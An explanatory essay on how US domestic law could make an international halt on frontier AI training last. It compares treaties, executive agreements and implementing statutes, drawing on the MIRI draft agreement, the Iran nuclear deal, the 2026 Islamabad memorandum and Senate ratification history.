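# How Domestic Law Could Bind Future Governments to an International Halt on Frontier AI

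## The legal forms an AI halt could take

A frontier AI halt is an agreed stop to developing AI systems more capable than a set limit. Governments would probably enforce one by capping computing power, since training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. No states have agreed to a halt, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, have drafted a full agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for the United States and China to adopt first, with other countries joining later. The researchers think the halt might have to last for decades.

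A twenty-year halt would pass through five US presidential elections and ten elections to the House of Representatives, and any of the winners might want to end it. Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump took it out and Joe Biden took it back in, and the nuclear deal with Iran went through similar reversals, according to Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022). Lawyers use "entrenchment" to mean making a rule harder to undo than an ordinary government decision. How far a country can entrench a promise to other countries depends partly on the legal form it gives that promise at home.

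### Bound abroad and bound at home

Whether international law binds the state is a separate question from whether the state's own law stops its government from leaving or breaking the agreement, though people often treat them as one.

Under international law, an agreement approved by the US Senate has the same status as one made by a president alone, according to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*. This is an extract from a 2026 draft by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars whose summaries of US law carry weight with courts. China could therefore hold the United States to either kind of agreement. But within the United States, the two differ considerably in who has to agree to them and how courts treat them.

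*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that the United States takes on a binding international obligation when it concludes an agreement. If the agreement needs a statute and Congress never passes one, the country may be in default. Conversely, Congress could ban large training runs without any international agreement. American companies would have to obey, but foreign governments would have no treaty to invoke if Congress later repealed the ban.

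Even a binding agreement usually lets states withdraw lawfully. The MIRI draft, for instance, would let a state leave on twelve months' notice. A government that follows the exit procedure does not breach the agreement, so how firmly the agreement binds future governments depends a good deal on who inside the country has the power to give notice.

### Six forms a US commitment could take

The weakest form is a **political commitment**, an international promise that its parties do not intend to be legally binding and that a president can drop at will. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one. The executive branch claims the power to make such commitments without a vote in Congress, and Congress has long disputed how far that power goes.

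A **sole executive agreement** binds the country under international law, and a president makes it on presidential authority alone. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War took this form. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements mainly where they settled financial claims with other countries. Lower courts have held that an agreement on a subject under Congress's authority gives way to a conflicting federal statute. The president who made the agreement, or any successor, can end it, and Mulligan finds no serious dispute about that.

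To make a **congressional-executive agreement**, the president needs an ordinary act of Congress, passed by both houses before or after the negotiation. The North American Free Trade Agreement is the familiar example. An arms-control example is the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons, which both governments meant to last five years while they negotiated a permanent one. Congress can order the president to end such an agreement. Whether a president can leave one without Congress is still disputed, at least for trade agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025).

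An **Article II treaty**, named for the article of the Constitution that describes the presidency, needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 attend. The president then ratifies it. The House has no vote. The Senate can attach conditions to its approval, which the president must accept in order to ratify. The Constitution has no rule on who may end a treaty, and in modern practice presidents have done it alone.

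(Mulligan lists one further kind of executive agreement, which a president makes under the authority of an earlier treaty. A halt treaty could leave matters such as inspection procedures to agreements of that kind.)

**Implementing legislation** is a statute that turns an international obligation into domestic duties, powers and penalties. It normally accompanies one of the forms above. Both houses must pass it, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each house override a veto. Only a later act of Congress can repeal it, although a president may choose not to enforce it.

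The last of the six legal forms is a **constitutional provision**. Under the usual procedure, two thirds of each house of Congress propose an amendment and three quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, ratify it. Removing it takes another amendment. It is the only one of the six that an ordinary act of Congress could not override, because the Constitution ranks above all statutes and international agreements.

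### Which form the United States actually uses

The Article II treaty is the only procedure the Constitution spells out for the federal government to make international agreements, but most binding agreements are now made in other ways. Between 1980 and 2000, the United States concluded 375 Article II treaties, about 12 percent of the total, and 2,744 other binding agreements. Counts covering longer periods use different sources and are not strictly comparable, but they also show a shift away from treaties.

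| Period | Article II treaties | Executive agreements | Treaties as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 years under the Constitution | 60 | 27 | 69% |
| 1939–1989 | 702 | 11,698 | 6% |
| 1989–2016 | 388 | 6,172 | 6% |

The first two rows come from The ALI Adviser and the third from lecture slides on the Midcoast Forum's website. The number of new treaties has fallen further since. The Senate approved an average of slightly more than fifteen a year from 1930 to 1999, and George W. Bush sent it well over a hundred during his two terms. By the start of the third year of his first term, Trump had sent it one, an amendment to a fisheries agreement, according to Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?*.

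These figures give a fisheries amendment the same weight as a nuclear arms treaty, and they leave out political commitments. They can also suggest that presidents act alone more often than they do. The ALI Adviser cites a study of agreements from 1946 to 1972 in which 88.3 percent rested at least partly on a statute and only 5.5 percent on presidential authority alone. A president who made a halt as a sole executive agreement would therefore be using a fairly rare form for an unusually large commitment.

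A court challenge probably could not force a president to choose a different form. No court has specified which agreements must go to the Senate, and when opponents of the North American trade agreement argued that it should have gone there, a federal appeals court declined to decide, treating the matter as a political question. In practice, the executive branch chooses, and the State Department considers eight factors. Several of them favor submitting a halt to Congress or the Senate. They include whether the agreement carries risks for the nation as a whole, whether it will affect state laws, whether it needs new legislation and how long it will last. Past practice is another factor, and arms control agreements have mostly gone through the Senate. A 1961 statute also generally bars the executive from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its forces or armaments without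 a treaty or an act of Congress. It is an open question whether a cap on training AI models would count as a limit on armaments.

### Later laws and later legislatures

Suppose the Senate approves a halt treaty in 2028 that US courts can apply directly. In 2033 a new Congress passes a statute that licenses training runs above the treaty's cap, and a company carries one out. A US court would apply the 2033 statute, and the company would have broken no American law. The United States would still be in breach of the treaty, and the other parties could respond as international law allows.

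Under the later-in-time rule, when a federal statute conflicts with a treaty that courts can apply directly, courts follow whichever is more recent because it is the "latest expression of the sovereign will", as the Supreme Court put it in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). A new treaty of this kind can therefore displace an old statute, and vice versa. The rule does not apply to treaty terms that courts cannot enforce without a statute, because those terms never displaced domestic law.

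The rule rests on a more general principle, that one legislature cannot bind the next. If Congress banned frontier training and declared the ban permanent, the next Congress could still repeal it by the ordinary procedure. A treaty would not change this, because the Court held in the same 1888 case that legislation carrying out a treaty is "as much subject to modification and repeal" as legislation on anything else.

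A statute is still somewhat durable, because repealing it takes the same steps as enacting it. A president who wants to repeal the ban needs both houses to agree, while Congress needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. This protection is strongest under divided government and weakens sharply when a party that wants the ban gone controls the House, the Senate and the White House.

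### What a halt would require, and of whom

The MIRI draft is a concrete example of what these laws would have to implement. Its central rule caps training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. States would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the cap, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft mentions an estimate that developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ by 2025. A separate limit of 10²³ would stop developers from substantially upgrading existing models.

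The draft would control chips so that compliance with the cap could be checked. Within 120 days, each state would find every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI models on them under continuous monitoring, but any chips whose use inspectors could not verify would have to be switched off. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

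The halt would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues propose that states ban or supervise work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites. Finally, their proposal allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites, with access within 24 hours and at most twenty a year in any one country. Each inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China while they are the only members of the governing council, so either could block an inspection of itself.

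Governments would carry out some of these duties themselves, such as ending their own training runs, not interfering with each other's surveillance satellites and handing over information. A president could order much of that without new legislation. But in the United States, private companies train the models, own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers, and none of them would be a party to the agreement. The government would need domestic law to hold these companies to the training cap, the rules on registering and moving chips, the research ban and the inspectors' right to enter data centres. It would also need domestic law to void non-disclosure agreements when employees report violations.

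Existing statutes would enforce only part of a halt. Export-control law already restricts the sharing of sensitive technology with foreigners, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to publish, but neither limits how large a training run an American company may carry out at home. A president acting alone would have particular difficulty imposing penalties. Mulligan cites lower-court decisions that an international agreement cannot by itself create criminal liability or spend public money, so both need Congress. A halt would involve both, because the draft requires states to pass whatever statutes they need to punish banned research, and Scher and colleagues expect that the government might have to compensate owners if it seized their chips. As precedents for such legislation, they cite the 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention and the changes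 Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

Such a statute would be awkward to write because the limits of a halt could change. The draft allows its technical body to change the training cap, the size of a covered cluster and the boundaries of banned research as the technology develops, and urgent changes could take effect immediately for thirty days. A statute that fixed the training cap at 10²⁴ would soon be out of date. Congress would have to give a federal agency the power to adjust the domestic limits, and each new president would choose the people who run that agency.

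## The case for an executive deal, and what happened to the Iran nuclear agreement

The main advantage of halting AI through an executive deal, whether a political commitment or a sole executive agreement, would be speed. If an accident persuaded Washington and Beijing that they had to stop large training runs within weeks, a treaty would probably come too late. The Senate took more than eight months to approve New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia, after the two presidents signed it. By contrast, Donald Trump announced a memorandum to end the war with Iran on 14 June 2026 and formally signed it on 17 June. By 22 June, the Treasury had suspended sanctions on Iranian oil.

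An executive deal also needs far fewer votes. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty. To stop an executive deal by statute, Congress has to override the president's veto, so 34 senators or 146 House members can save the deal. A halt that most senators supported could therefore fail as a treaty but survive as an executive deal.

The two governments could also adjust an executive deal easily. A treaty can let a technical body change the training cap, as the MIRI draft does, but a substantial change that its drafters had not foreseen would normally go back to the Senate. Under an executive deal, an exchange of letters might be enough. Tess Bridgeman, a former Obama White House lawyer, makes a general case for this flexibility in Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*. Negotiators often have to agree on a freeze before they can agree on anything else, and they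 need to be able to offer something in return immediately. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, the United States gave Iran some sanctions relief under an interim arrangement while the two sides worked on the full one. An AI halt could likewise begin with a pause of a few months while negotiators wrote a treaty.

Finally, governments would want to keep some terms of a halt secret, such as the methods they use to find hidden chips or the location of military computing clusters. An executive deal makes this easier, although Congress has limited how much a president can conceal.

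### What a president has to disclose

Under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, the Secretary of State must publish most international agreements on the State Department's website within 120 days after they take effect. The Act now covers many non-binding deals too. It exempts classified agreements, agreements about military operations, and non-binding agreements relating to the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, according to the court opinion reproduced in law.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026). A president could probably classify the inspection annexes of a halt. If the Pentagon ran the American side of a non-binding deal, the exemption might cover much more than the annexes.

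The State Department has also published less than the Act appears to require. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, sued the department on 6 March 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*. It alleges that the department had posted no binding agreement that took effect after June 2025. The missing texts included deals with Costa Rica and Panama on accepting deported citizens of other countries, and a minerals deal with Ukraine. On 31 August, Judge James Boasberg let most of the suit proceed but dismissed a broader claim about the department's future conduct. He has not yet decided whether the department broke the law. In *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*, Anderson (2026) suspects that the lapses had something to do with the thousands of employees who have left since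 early 2025, and does not blame the department's career staff.

Secrecy also weakens political support for a deal. Before the White House released the 2026 Iran memorandum, Republican senator Thom Tillis asked, "if it's a secret deal, then how can I take it seriously" (Roll Call, *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*, 2026). A halt would depend on Congress for penalties and money, so a president who hid its terms would be asking legislators to fund something they had not seen. AI companies would also need to read any rule they had to follow.

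### How the Iran deal became a political commitment

The best-known test of the executive route is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted close inspection and tight limits on its nuclear programme. In return, the other parties agreed to lift the sanctions they had imposed over that programme.

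In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They warned that without the approval of Congress the deal would be a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". The group also had thirteen more senators than it needed to defeat a treaty.

The Obama administration claimed even less legal force for the deal than the senators had assumed. Mike Pompeo, then a congressman, had asked why the text had no signatures. In November 2015, the State Department replied by letter that the JCPOA consisted of political commitments and was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, Lawfare reported. Two law professors, Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, had disputed the senators' view of the deal's legal status. Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right*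 (2015) concluded that the letter settled the argument in the senators' favor.

Congress had meanwhile insisted on a vote by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) in May 2015, with broad support from both parties. The act requires the president to send Congress any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme within five days, "regardless of whether it is legally binding or not". The president may not relax statutory sanctions during the review period that follows, which normally lasts thirty days. If Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval in that time, the president cannot grant that relief at all. Disapproval would not invalidate the agreement itself, as the Congressional Research Service noted in an analysis quoted in States Newsroom's *Republicans in US Senate left in dark by Trump on Iran deal* (2026). Iran would almost certainly abandon the agreement, though, since it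 wanted the deal for the sanctions relief.

The disapproval resolution failed in September 2015. Fifty-eight senators, including the Democrat Chuck Schumer, voted to advance it, two short of the sixty needed to overcome a Democratic filibuster. The JCPOA therefore went ahead with the support of 42 senators, 25 fewer than a treaty requires.

The deal had already gained some support from international law. In July 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal and set out how earlier UN sanctions would end. Lawyers disagreed about whether the resolution had made some of the JCPOA's voluntary commitments binding, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Congressional testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2018), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, cites a legal opinion that the resolution did not oblige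 the United States to lift its own sanctions. The dispute mattered little inside the United States, because the president and Congress had the domestic authority to restore sanctions even if doing so violated international law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018).

### The American promises that rested on waivers

By January 2016, Iran had shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium, dismantled much of its enrichment equipment and poured concrete into the core of the one reactor that could have made weapons-grade plutonium. After international inspectors confirmed these steps, the United States and the European Union suspended their main nuclear sanctions.

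Iran could not easily reverse what it had done, but the American side of the deal was much easier to undo because Congress never repealed the sanctions laws. Obama's officials instead used a power in those laws that let a president waive particular sanctions for a limited time.

| What the United States promised | How it carried out the promise | What a later president could do |
|---|---|---|
| To stop applying sanctions that Congress had written into law, including those on oil and banking | Waivers, most of them lasting 120 or 180 days | Let the waivers lapse |
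| To end sanctions that presidents had imposed by executive order | Obama revoked the orders | Issue new orders |
| To take certain people and companies off sanctions lists | The Treasury removed their names | Have the Treasury put them back |
| To seek the repeal of the sanctions laws by October 2023 | The date had not arrived when the United States left | Decline to ask Congress |

Because of the waivers, the JCPOA needed a new presidential decision every few months. In October 2017, the Center for a New American Security urged Congress to keep the waivers in place for as long as Iran complied, but Congress did not do so (CNAS 2017). The same month, Trump declined to give Congress one of the regular certifications that INARA required. This opened a sixty-day window in which both houses could have restored the sanctions by simple majorities, under fast-track rules that prevented a filibuster.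 Republicans controlled both houses but let the window close without a vote.

Trump kept renewing the waivers until 8 May 2018, when he announced that the United States would leave the JCPOA and restore the sanctions it had lifted. Businesses had up to 180 days to wind down their dealings with Iran. Trump left without asking Congress, and he did not need to consult it or give the other parties notice. Both the Obama and Trump administrations had treated the deal as non-binding, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that month, and on that reading no law prevented a president from leaving. A Yale Law Journal essay, *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, argues, by contrast, that Congress should have a part even in leaving political agreements such as this one.

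### Iran's response and the return of UN sanctions

Iran kept to the main nuclear limits for about a year after the American exit, then exceeded them in stages from the middle of 2019. The JCPOA had capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, which is enough for power reactors. By April 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Joe Biden's administration held talks on returning to the deal but never rejoined. Iran asked for a guarantee that a later president would not leave again, and American negotiators could not give one.

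Resolution 2231 contained a stronger mechanism against Iran, called "snapback". Any state still taking part in the JCPOA could notify the Security Council that another party had seriously failed to meet its commitments. UN sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies on the Council could not stop the sanctions from returning. The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because Washington had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the power expired, and the sanctions returned a month later despite objections from Russia and China.

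Snapback shows that negotiators can make a penalty hard to block even when the underlying deal is political. But it only protected the other parties against Iran. When the United States left, Iran's practical remedy was to stop keeping its own promises. If the United States left a halt agreement with the same imbalance, China would be free to resume training, which would punish the United States but also end the halt.

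### The Islamabad Memorandum of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran twice in the year before June 2026, and the second attack, in February 2026, began the war that Trump's memorandum was meant to end. The fourteen-point memorandum allowed sixty days to negotiate a final deal, according to Pakistan Today's *US releases Islamabad MoU text with Iran* (2026). Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to leave its nuclear programme as it stood. The United States promised to begin lifting its naval blockade, to impose no new sanctions, and to issue waivers for Iranian oil exports "immediately".

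The memorandum's legal form is unclear. Both presidents signed it, and it uses words such as "undertake" and "agree", which lawyers associate with binding agreements. But it lacks the usual clauses on when it takes effect, how the parties settle disputes and how either can end it. Orde Kittrie, formerly the State Department's lead lawyer on nuclear affairs, discusses these features in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*. He suggests that the two governments jointly declare which kind of agreement they meant to sign.

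Several Republican senators argued that a final deal would last only if it went through Congress. James Lankford of Oklahoma told Semafor that an executive agreement can outlive a presidency, but only if the next president chooses to keep it. John Hoeven of North Dakota told States Newsroom that ratification by Congress "gives it longevity", because a new president could not then change the deal by executive order. Tillis thought Obama had made a mistake by not securing a treaty in 2015, and that without one a new deal would be good for only two and a half years, roughly the time left in Trump's term. Their argument was much the same as the one in the 2015 letter, but they were now applying it to a president of their own party.

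Congress already had a law for this situation, INARA, which has no expiry date and covers political commitments and side letters as well as binding texts. The White House sent Congress the memorandum on 18 June, which started the thirty-day bar on sanctions relief. Four days later the Treasury issued a licence suspending the oil sanctions. Kittrie and Duncan Hollis, a former State Department treaty lawyer, conclude in Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026) that the licence "appears inconsistent" with INARA. They also found no sign that the administration had sent Congress three other things the law requires: the side agreements officials had mentioned in public, a report on whether the United States could verify Iran's compliance, and a presidential certification that the deal met American non-proliferation goals.

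Their conclusion is hedged partly because the administration's reasoning is secret. It was apparently relying on a Justice Department opinion that some or all of INARA did not apply, but neither the White House nor the department had published that opinion. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, tried to anticipate the arguments in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*. The administration might say the memorandum was only an outline of a later nuclear agreement. Goldsmith answers that Iran had made promises that applied at once, including the freeze on its programme. The administration might also say that INARA covered only the 2015 deal. Goldsmith considers this its best argument, but the law's central duties refer to any agreement relating to Iran's nuclear programme. Finally, it might argue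 that the Constitution bars Congress from interrupting a president's diplomacy, which Goldsmith thinks would go well beyond anything the Supreme Court has held.

Bridgeman agrees that INARA applied but thinks Congress should repeal it. She argues that the law left Trump to choose between breaking it and withholding relief he had promised in order to end a war. Her argument is the best objection to putting a waiting period into a law on AI agreements. If a halt began in an emergency, thirty days could be a long time for the other side to wait for its part of the bargain. Congress could allow limited, reversible steps during the review. Bridgeman suggests a similar amendment to INARA as the second-best option after repeal.

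Bridgeman and Goldsmith agreed with Hollis and Kittrie on the legal question, although they had served presidents of different parties and did not all want the same Iran policy. The administration issued the licence anyway. Goldsmith had predicted that nobody would stop it. A vote of disapproval would have needed two thirds of both houses to survive a veto, and a court would probably have held that members of Congress lacked standing to sue because they had suffered no injury that courts can remedy. Jonas and Davidson (2022) had already criticised INARA for providing no recourse against a president who ignores it. A review law for AI agreements would need to provide stronger recourse, such as an express right to sue, though the Constitution limits Congress's power to create one.

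### What became of the memorandum

The oil licence lasted fifteen days. The Treasury revoked it on 7 July after projectiles struck three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026). Raufoglu's *US Strikes Iran, Revokes Oil License As Cease-Fire Wobbles* reports that the United States accused Iran of attacking commercial shipping and began a new round of strikes. INARA's thirty-day bar had more than a week left, so the licence was in force only during the period when, on Hollis and Kittrie's reading, the president had no power to grant it.

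The sixty-day period for reaching a final deal ended in August without one. In September an Iranian official said efforts to revive the memorandum were under way, according to Dunya News' *Iran says efforts underway for revival of Islamabad memorandum with US* (2026). In November, Pakistan's foreign minister still called the memorandum the only route to a settlement. By then the talks had stalled over security guarantees and shipping through the strait, according to EconoTimes' *Pakistan Says It Will Continue Efforts to Restart U.S.-Iran Talks* (2026).

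On 8 December, Dunya News' *Islamabad memorandum no longer on agenda, send new proposal* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, no longer considered the memorandum part of the negotiations. Through mediators, Iran had sent Washington a new proposal based largely on the same framework and was waiting for an answer. Araghchi's main condition was a credible guarantee that the war would not resume.

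The deal broke down in three weeks under the president who had signed it, so the senators' prediction about the next president was never tested. Approval by Congress might have made the oil relief lawful, but it would not have stopped the attacks on shipping or required Trump to tolerate them.

### Did the JCPOA fail because it was not a treaty?

*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that Obama's choice of legal form contributed to the JCPOA's failure and to the American exit. It criticises the administration for neither submitting the deal as a treaty nor arranging in advance for Congress to approve it afterwards.

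This is persuasive about how the United States left. The deal had no notice period, and a president could end American participation by refusing to sign the next set of waivers. Leaving did not clearly breach any law, so Trump did not have to defend an illegal act at home or abroad. In late 2017, Congress had an easy chance to restore the sanctions and did nothing, which suggests that a rule requiring its consent to leave might have kept the United States in the deal for longer. This is weak evidence, because Trump had not asked Congress to restore the sanctions at that point. Legislators who preferred to leave the decision to him might have voted differently if he had insisted.

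The choice of form explains much less about why Trump wanted to leave. He objected that some of the nuclear limits would expire after ten or fifteen years, and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Those objections would also have applied to a treaty with the same terms. Presidents have left Senate-approved treaties without asking Congress, so a treaty would not necessarily have kept the United States in.

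Comparing the deal with a treaty is also somewhat unrealistic, because Obama could not have got a treaty with these terms through the Senate in 2015. At least 47 senators opposed him before the text existed, and 58 voted against him afterwards. To get 67 votes, he would have needed a deal that Republicans liked much better, and Iran might have refused to sign it. The opposition that ruled out a treaty also helped elect a president who had promised to abandon the deal. Agreements with little political support tend to take weak legal forms, and they would probably break more often than others even if legal form had no effect.

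The realistic alternative to the JCPOA was probably no deal, and compared with that it achieved a fair amount. The United States took part for 28 months after sanctions relief began, nearly 16 of them under a president who had campaigned against it, and Iran stayed within the main limits for well over three years. An AI halt that lasted that long could give negotiators time to draft something more durable, but it would fall well short of the decades that the MIRI researchers have in mind.

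A president would also find an AI halt harder to carry out alone than the JCPOA. Congress had already written waiver powers into the sanctions laws, so Obama could meet most of the American commitments by waiving sanctions. A waiver can't stop a company from training a model, so until Congress passed a ban, American compliance with an executive deal would depend largely on companies' willingness to stop.

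## The case for a Senate-ratified treaty

The Iran deal survived in 2015 with the support of 42 senators, none of them Republicans. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs the votes of many senators from both. Supporters of a treaty think this broad support makes it last. If 67 senators approved an AI halt, some would belong to whichever party next took the White House from the other. They would have defended the halt to their voters, and a president from their party who wanted to end it would have to argue with them first.

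The vote would also give China evidence that the president intended to keep the halt. A president who expected to drop it within two years would have little reason to spend months bargaining for 67 votes. The political scientist Lisa Martin formalized this idea in 2005. In her model, presidents who mean to keep a promise accept the political effort a treaty requires, while less committed presidents choose a form of agreement that requires less. Foreign governments can therefore infer a president's commitment from the form chosen.

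A democratic argument also supports the high threshold. An international commitment can limit what later majorities can do, so it seems fair to require a large majority at the start. *Treaties' End*, a 2008 article by the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway that mostly opposes the treaty procedure, quotes this argument from the political theorist Robert Dahl. It applies with some force to a halt that might last for decades. Dahl nevertheless preferred approval by both houses, because he thought the House had become too important in foreign policy to leave out.

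### From submission to ratification

The president sends the treaty to the Senate, which refers treaties on every subject to the Foreign Relations Committee. If a majority of the committee's members support the treaty, they send the full Senate a resolution of advice and consent. Senators can amend the resolution by a simple majority, but approving it takes two thirds of those present. Approval allows the president to ratify the treaty, but the president can still decline.

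None of these steps has a deadline, and Hathaway points out that the president cannot force a vote. In January 2008, 48 treaties were waiting in the Senate, the oldest a labor convention submitted in 1949. By then the Senate had rejected only 21 treaties in its history, 12 of which had majority support. But that count leaves out treaties that presidents never negotiated because they expected to lose, a problem Representative Estes Kefauver raised in 1945.

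The chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee has a lot of influence over which treaties advance. Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican who distrusted international law, chaired the committee from 1995 to 2001, and the Senate approved few treaties in those years. A chair who opposed an AI halt could leave the treaty off the committee's agenda.

Senators can also attach conditions to their approval. A **reservation** changes what the United States agrees to, so the other parties may have to accept it too. An **understanding** records how the United States interprets a term. A **declaration** usually deals with policy or the treaty's effect at home. When the Senate approved the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it declared that American courts could not apply the treaty's central articles directly. The Senate can also make its approval depend on a later statute,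 as it did with the Genocide Convention in 1986.

Some Senate conditions would make a halt harder to run. Senators might well insist on approving every change to the training cap, and a cap that took 67 votes to adjust would soon fall behind the technology.

### What the votes cost in 1997 and 1999

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production and possession of chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit suspect sites at short notice. George H. W. Bush's administration signed it in January 1993, and Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. The Senate approved it 74–26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect internationally. Twenty-nine of the 55 Republicans voted in favor.

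Clinton made several concessions to win those votes. The resolution contained 28 conditions. One prohibited inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad, and another required search warrants when a site's owner refused to let inspectors in. Clinton also agreed to merge the government's independent arms control agency into the State Department, which Helms had wanted for years, though Helms still voted against the treaty. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, voted for it after Clinton promised, on the day of the vote, that he would be prepared to withdraw if other countries used the treaty's trade and assistance provisions to spread chemical weapons.

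An AI halt would raise similar issues, since inspectors would need access to private data centres and might want to take computing logs away for analysis. If senators required those logs to stay in the United States, China would probably demand the same rule for its own logs, and each side would find the other's compliance harder to check.

Clinton had much less success with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. He signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later, where Helms kept it in committee for two years. When Democrats demanded action in the autumn of 1999, Lott offered them a vote within two weeks. They accepted, then found they were far short of the 67 votes they needed. Clinton asked for a postponement and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one, but a small group of Republicans refused. On 13 October, 48 senators, only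 four of them Republicans, voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it and one voted "present".

Opponents objected mainly that monitors might not detect very small tests and that a permanent ban would rule out tests the country might one day need to keep its weapons reliable. Senators could raise similar objections to an AI halt, because small or scattered training runs are hard to detect and the country might later want more capable AI for its defence.

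The Senate's 1999 rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not restart American nuclear testing, which a moratorium had stopped in 1992, but it did long-term damage to the treaty. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, ratify it. China signed it on the same day as the United States and had still not ratified it a quarter of a century later. A failed Senate vote on an AI halt could likewise leave the American and Chinese governments worse off than no vote at all, because it would show Beijing how many senators were opposed.

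### Hathaway's argument for approval by both houses

Hathaway argues that a congressional-executive agreement is a more reliable promise than a Senate-ratified treaty, and she recommends it as long as Congress approves the finished text. If she is right, the effort of winning 67 votes is harder to justify. She thinks scholars have paid too much attention to the number of votes and too little to the law that applies afterwards. She does not make the same claim for agreements that presidents conclude under broad permissions from earlier statutes.

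Hathaway's first reason is that Congress may never pass the implementing legislation that many treaties need. The Senate approved the Basel Convention on hazardous waste in 1992, but the United States had still not ratified it when she wrote, because Congress had not passed the necessary statute. A halt treaty would face the same problem, because it would need the votes of 67 senators and then a majority of both houses. With a congressional-executive agreement, a single act could approve the halt and ban the training runs.

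The other reason is that Congress can use the approving act to bar the president from withdrawing unless a later statute allows it. Hathaway thinks such a limit has a firmer legal basis than any limit on withdrawing from a treaty, where the president's power is still disputed. The act would probably have to require a new statute, not just a vote of both houses, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", which let Congress block executive decisions without passing a law.

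Hathaway's route saves fewer votes than it seems to. Because of the filibuster, an ordinary bill usually needs sixty votes in the Senate, only seven fewer than a treaty, and it also needs a majority of the House. Hathaway replies that seven votes are a lot in a polarised Senate. When she ranked the senators of the mid-2000s from liberal to conservative, the 60th was Jim Talent of Missouri and the 67th was Chuck Hagel of Nebraska, who was clearly further to the right.

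Martin's argument also depends on that difference. A president who has to persuade someone like Hagel needs a broader coalition, which may be worth more than a better-drafted statute. Legal reasoning can't settle which matters more, but records of how long agreements last might help.

### Nyarko's test

Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) compares 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. It uses survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to compare how long patients live after different treatments. In most medical studies, some patients are still alive when the study ends, and leaving them out or counting them as dead would make the treatment look worse than it is. Survival analysis records that they lived at least that long, and estimates the risk of death in each period among patients who had survived until then.

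Nyarko's patients are international agreements. An agreement "dies" when it disappears from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of the agreements it considers binding. About 20 percent of them died during the study. The main model, known as a Cox model, can be written as:

yearly risk = baseline risk at that age × e^(b × treaty + controls)

Here "treaty" is 1 for an Article II treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. A negative *b* means that treaties are less likely to end in any given year. Nyarko found values of around −1.2, so a treaty's risk of ending was roughly 30 percent of a comparable executive agreement's.

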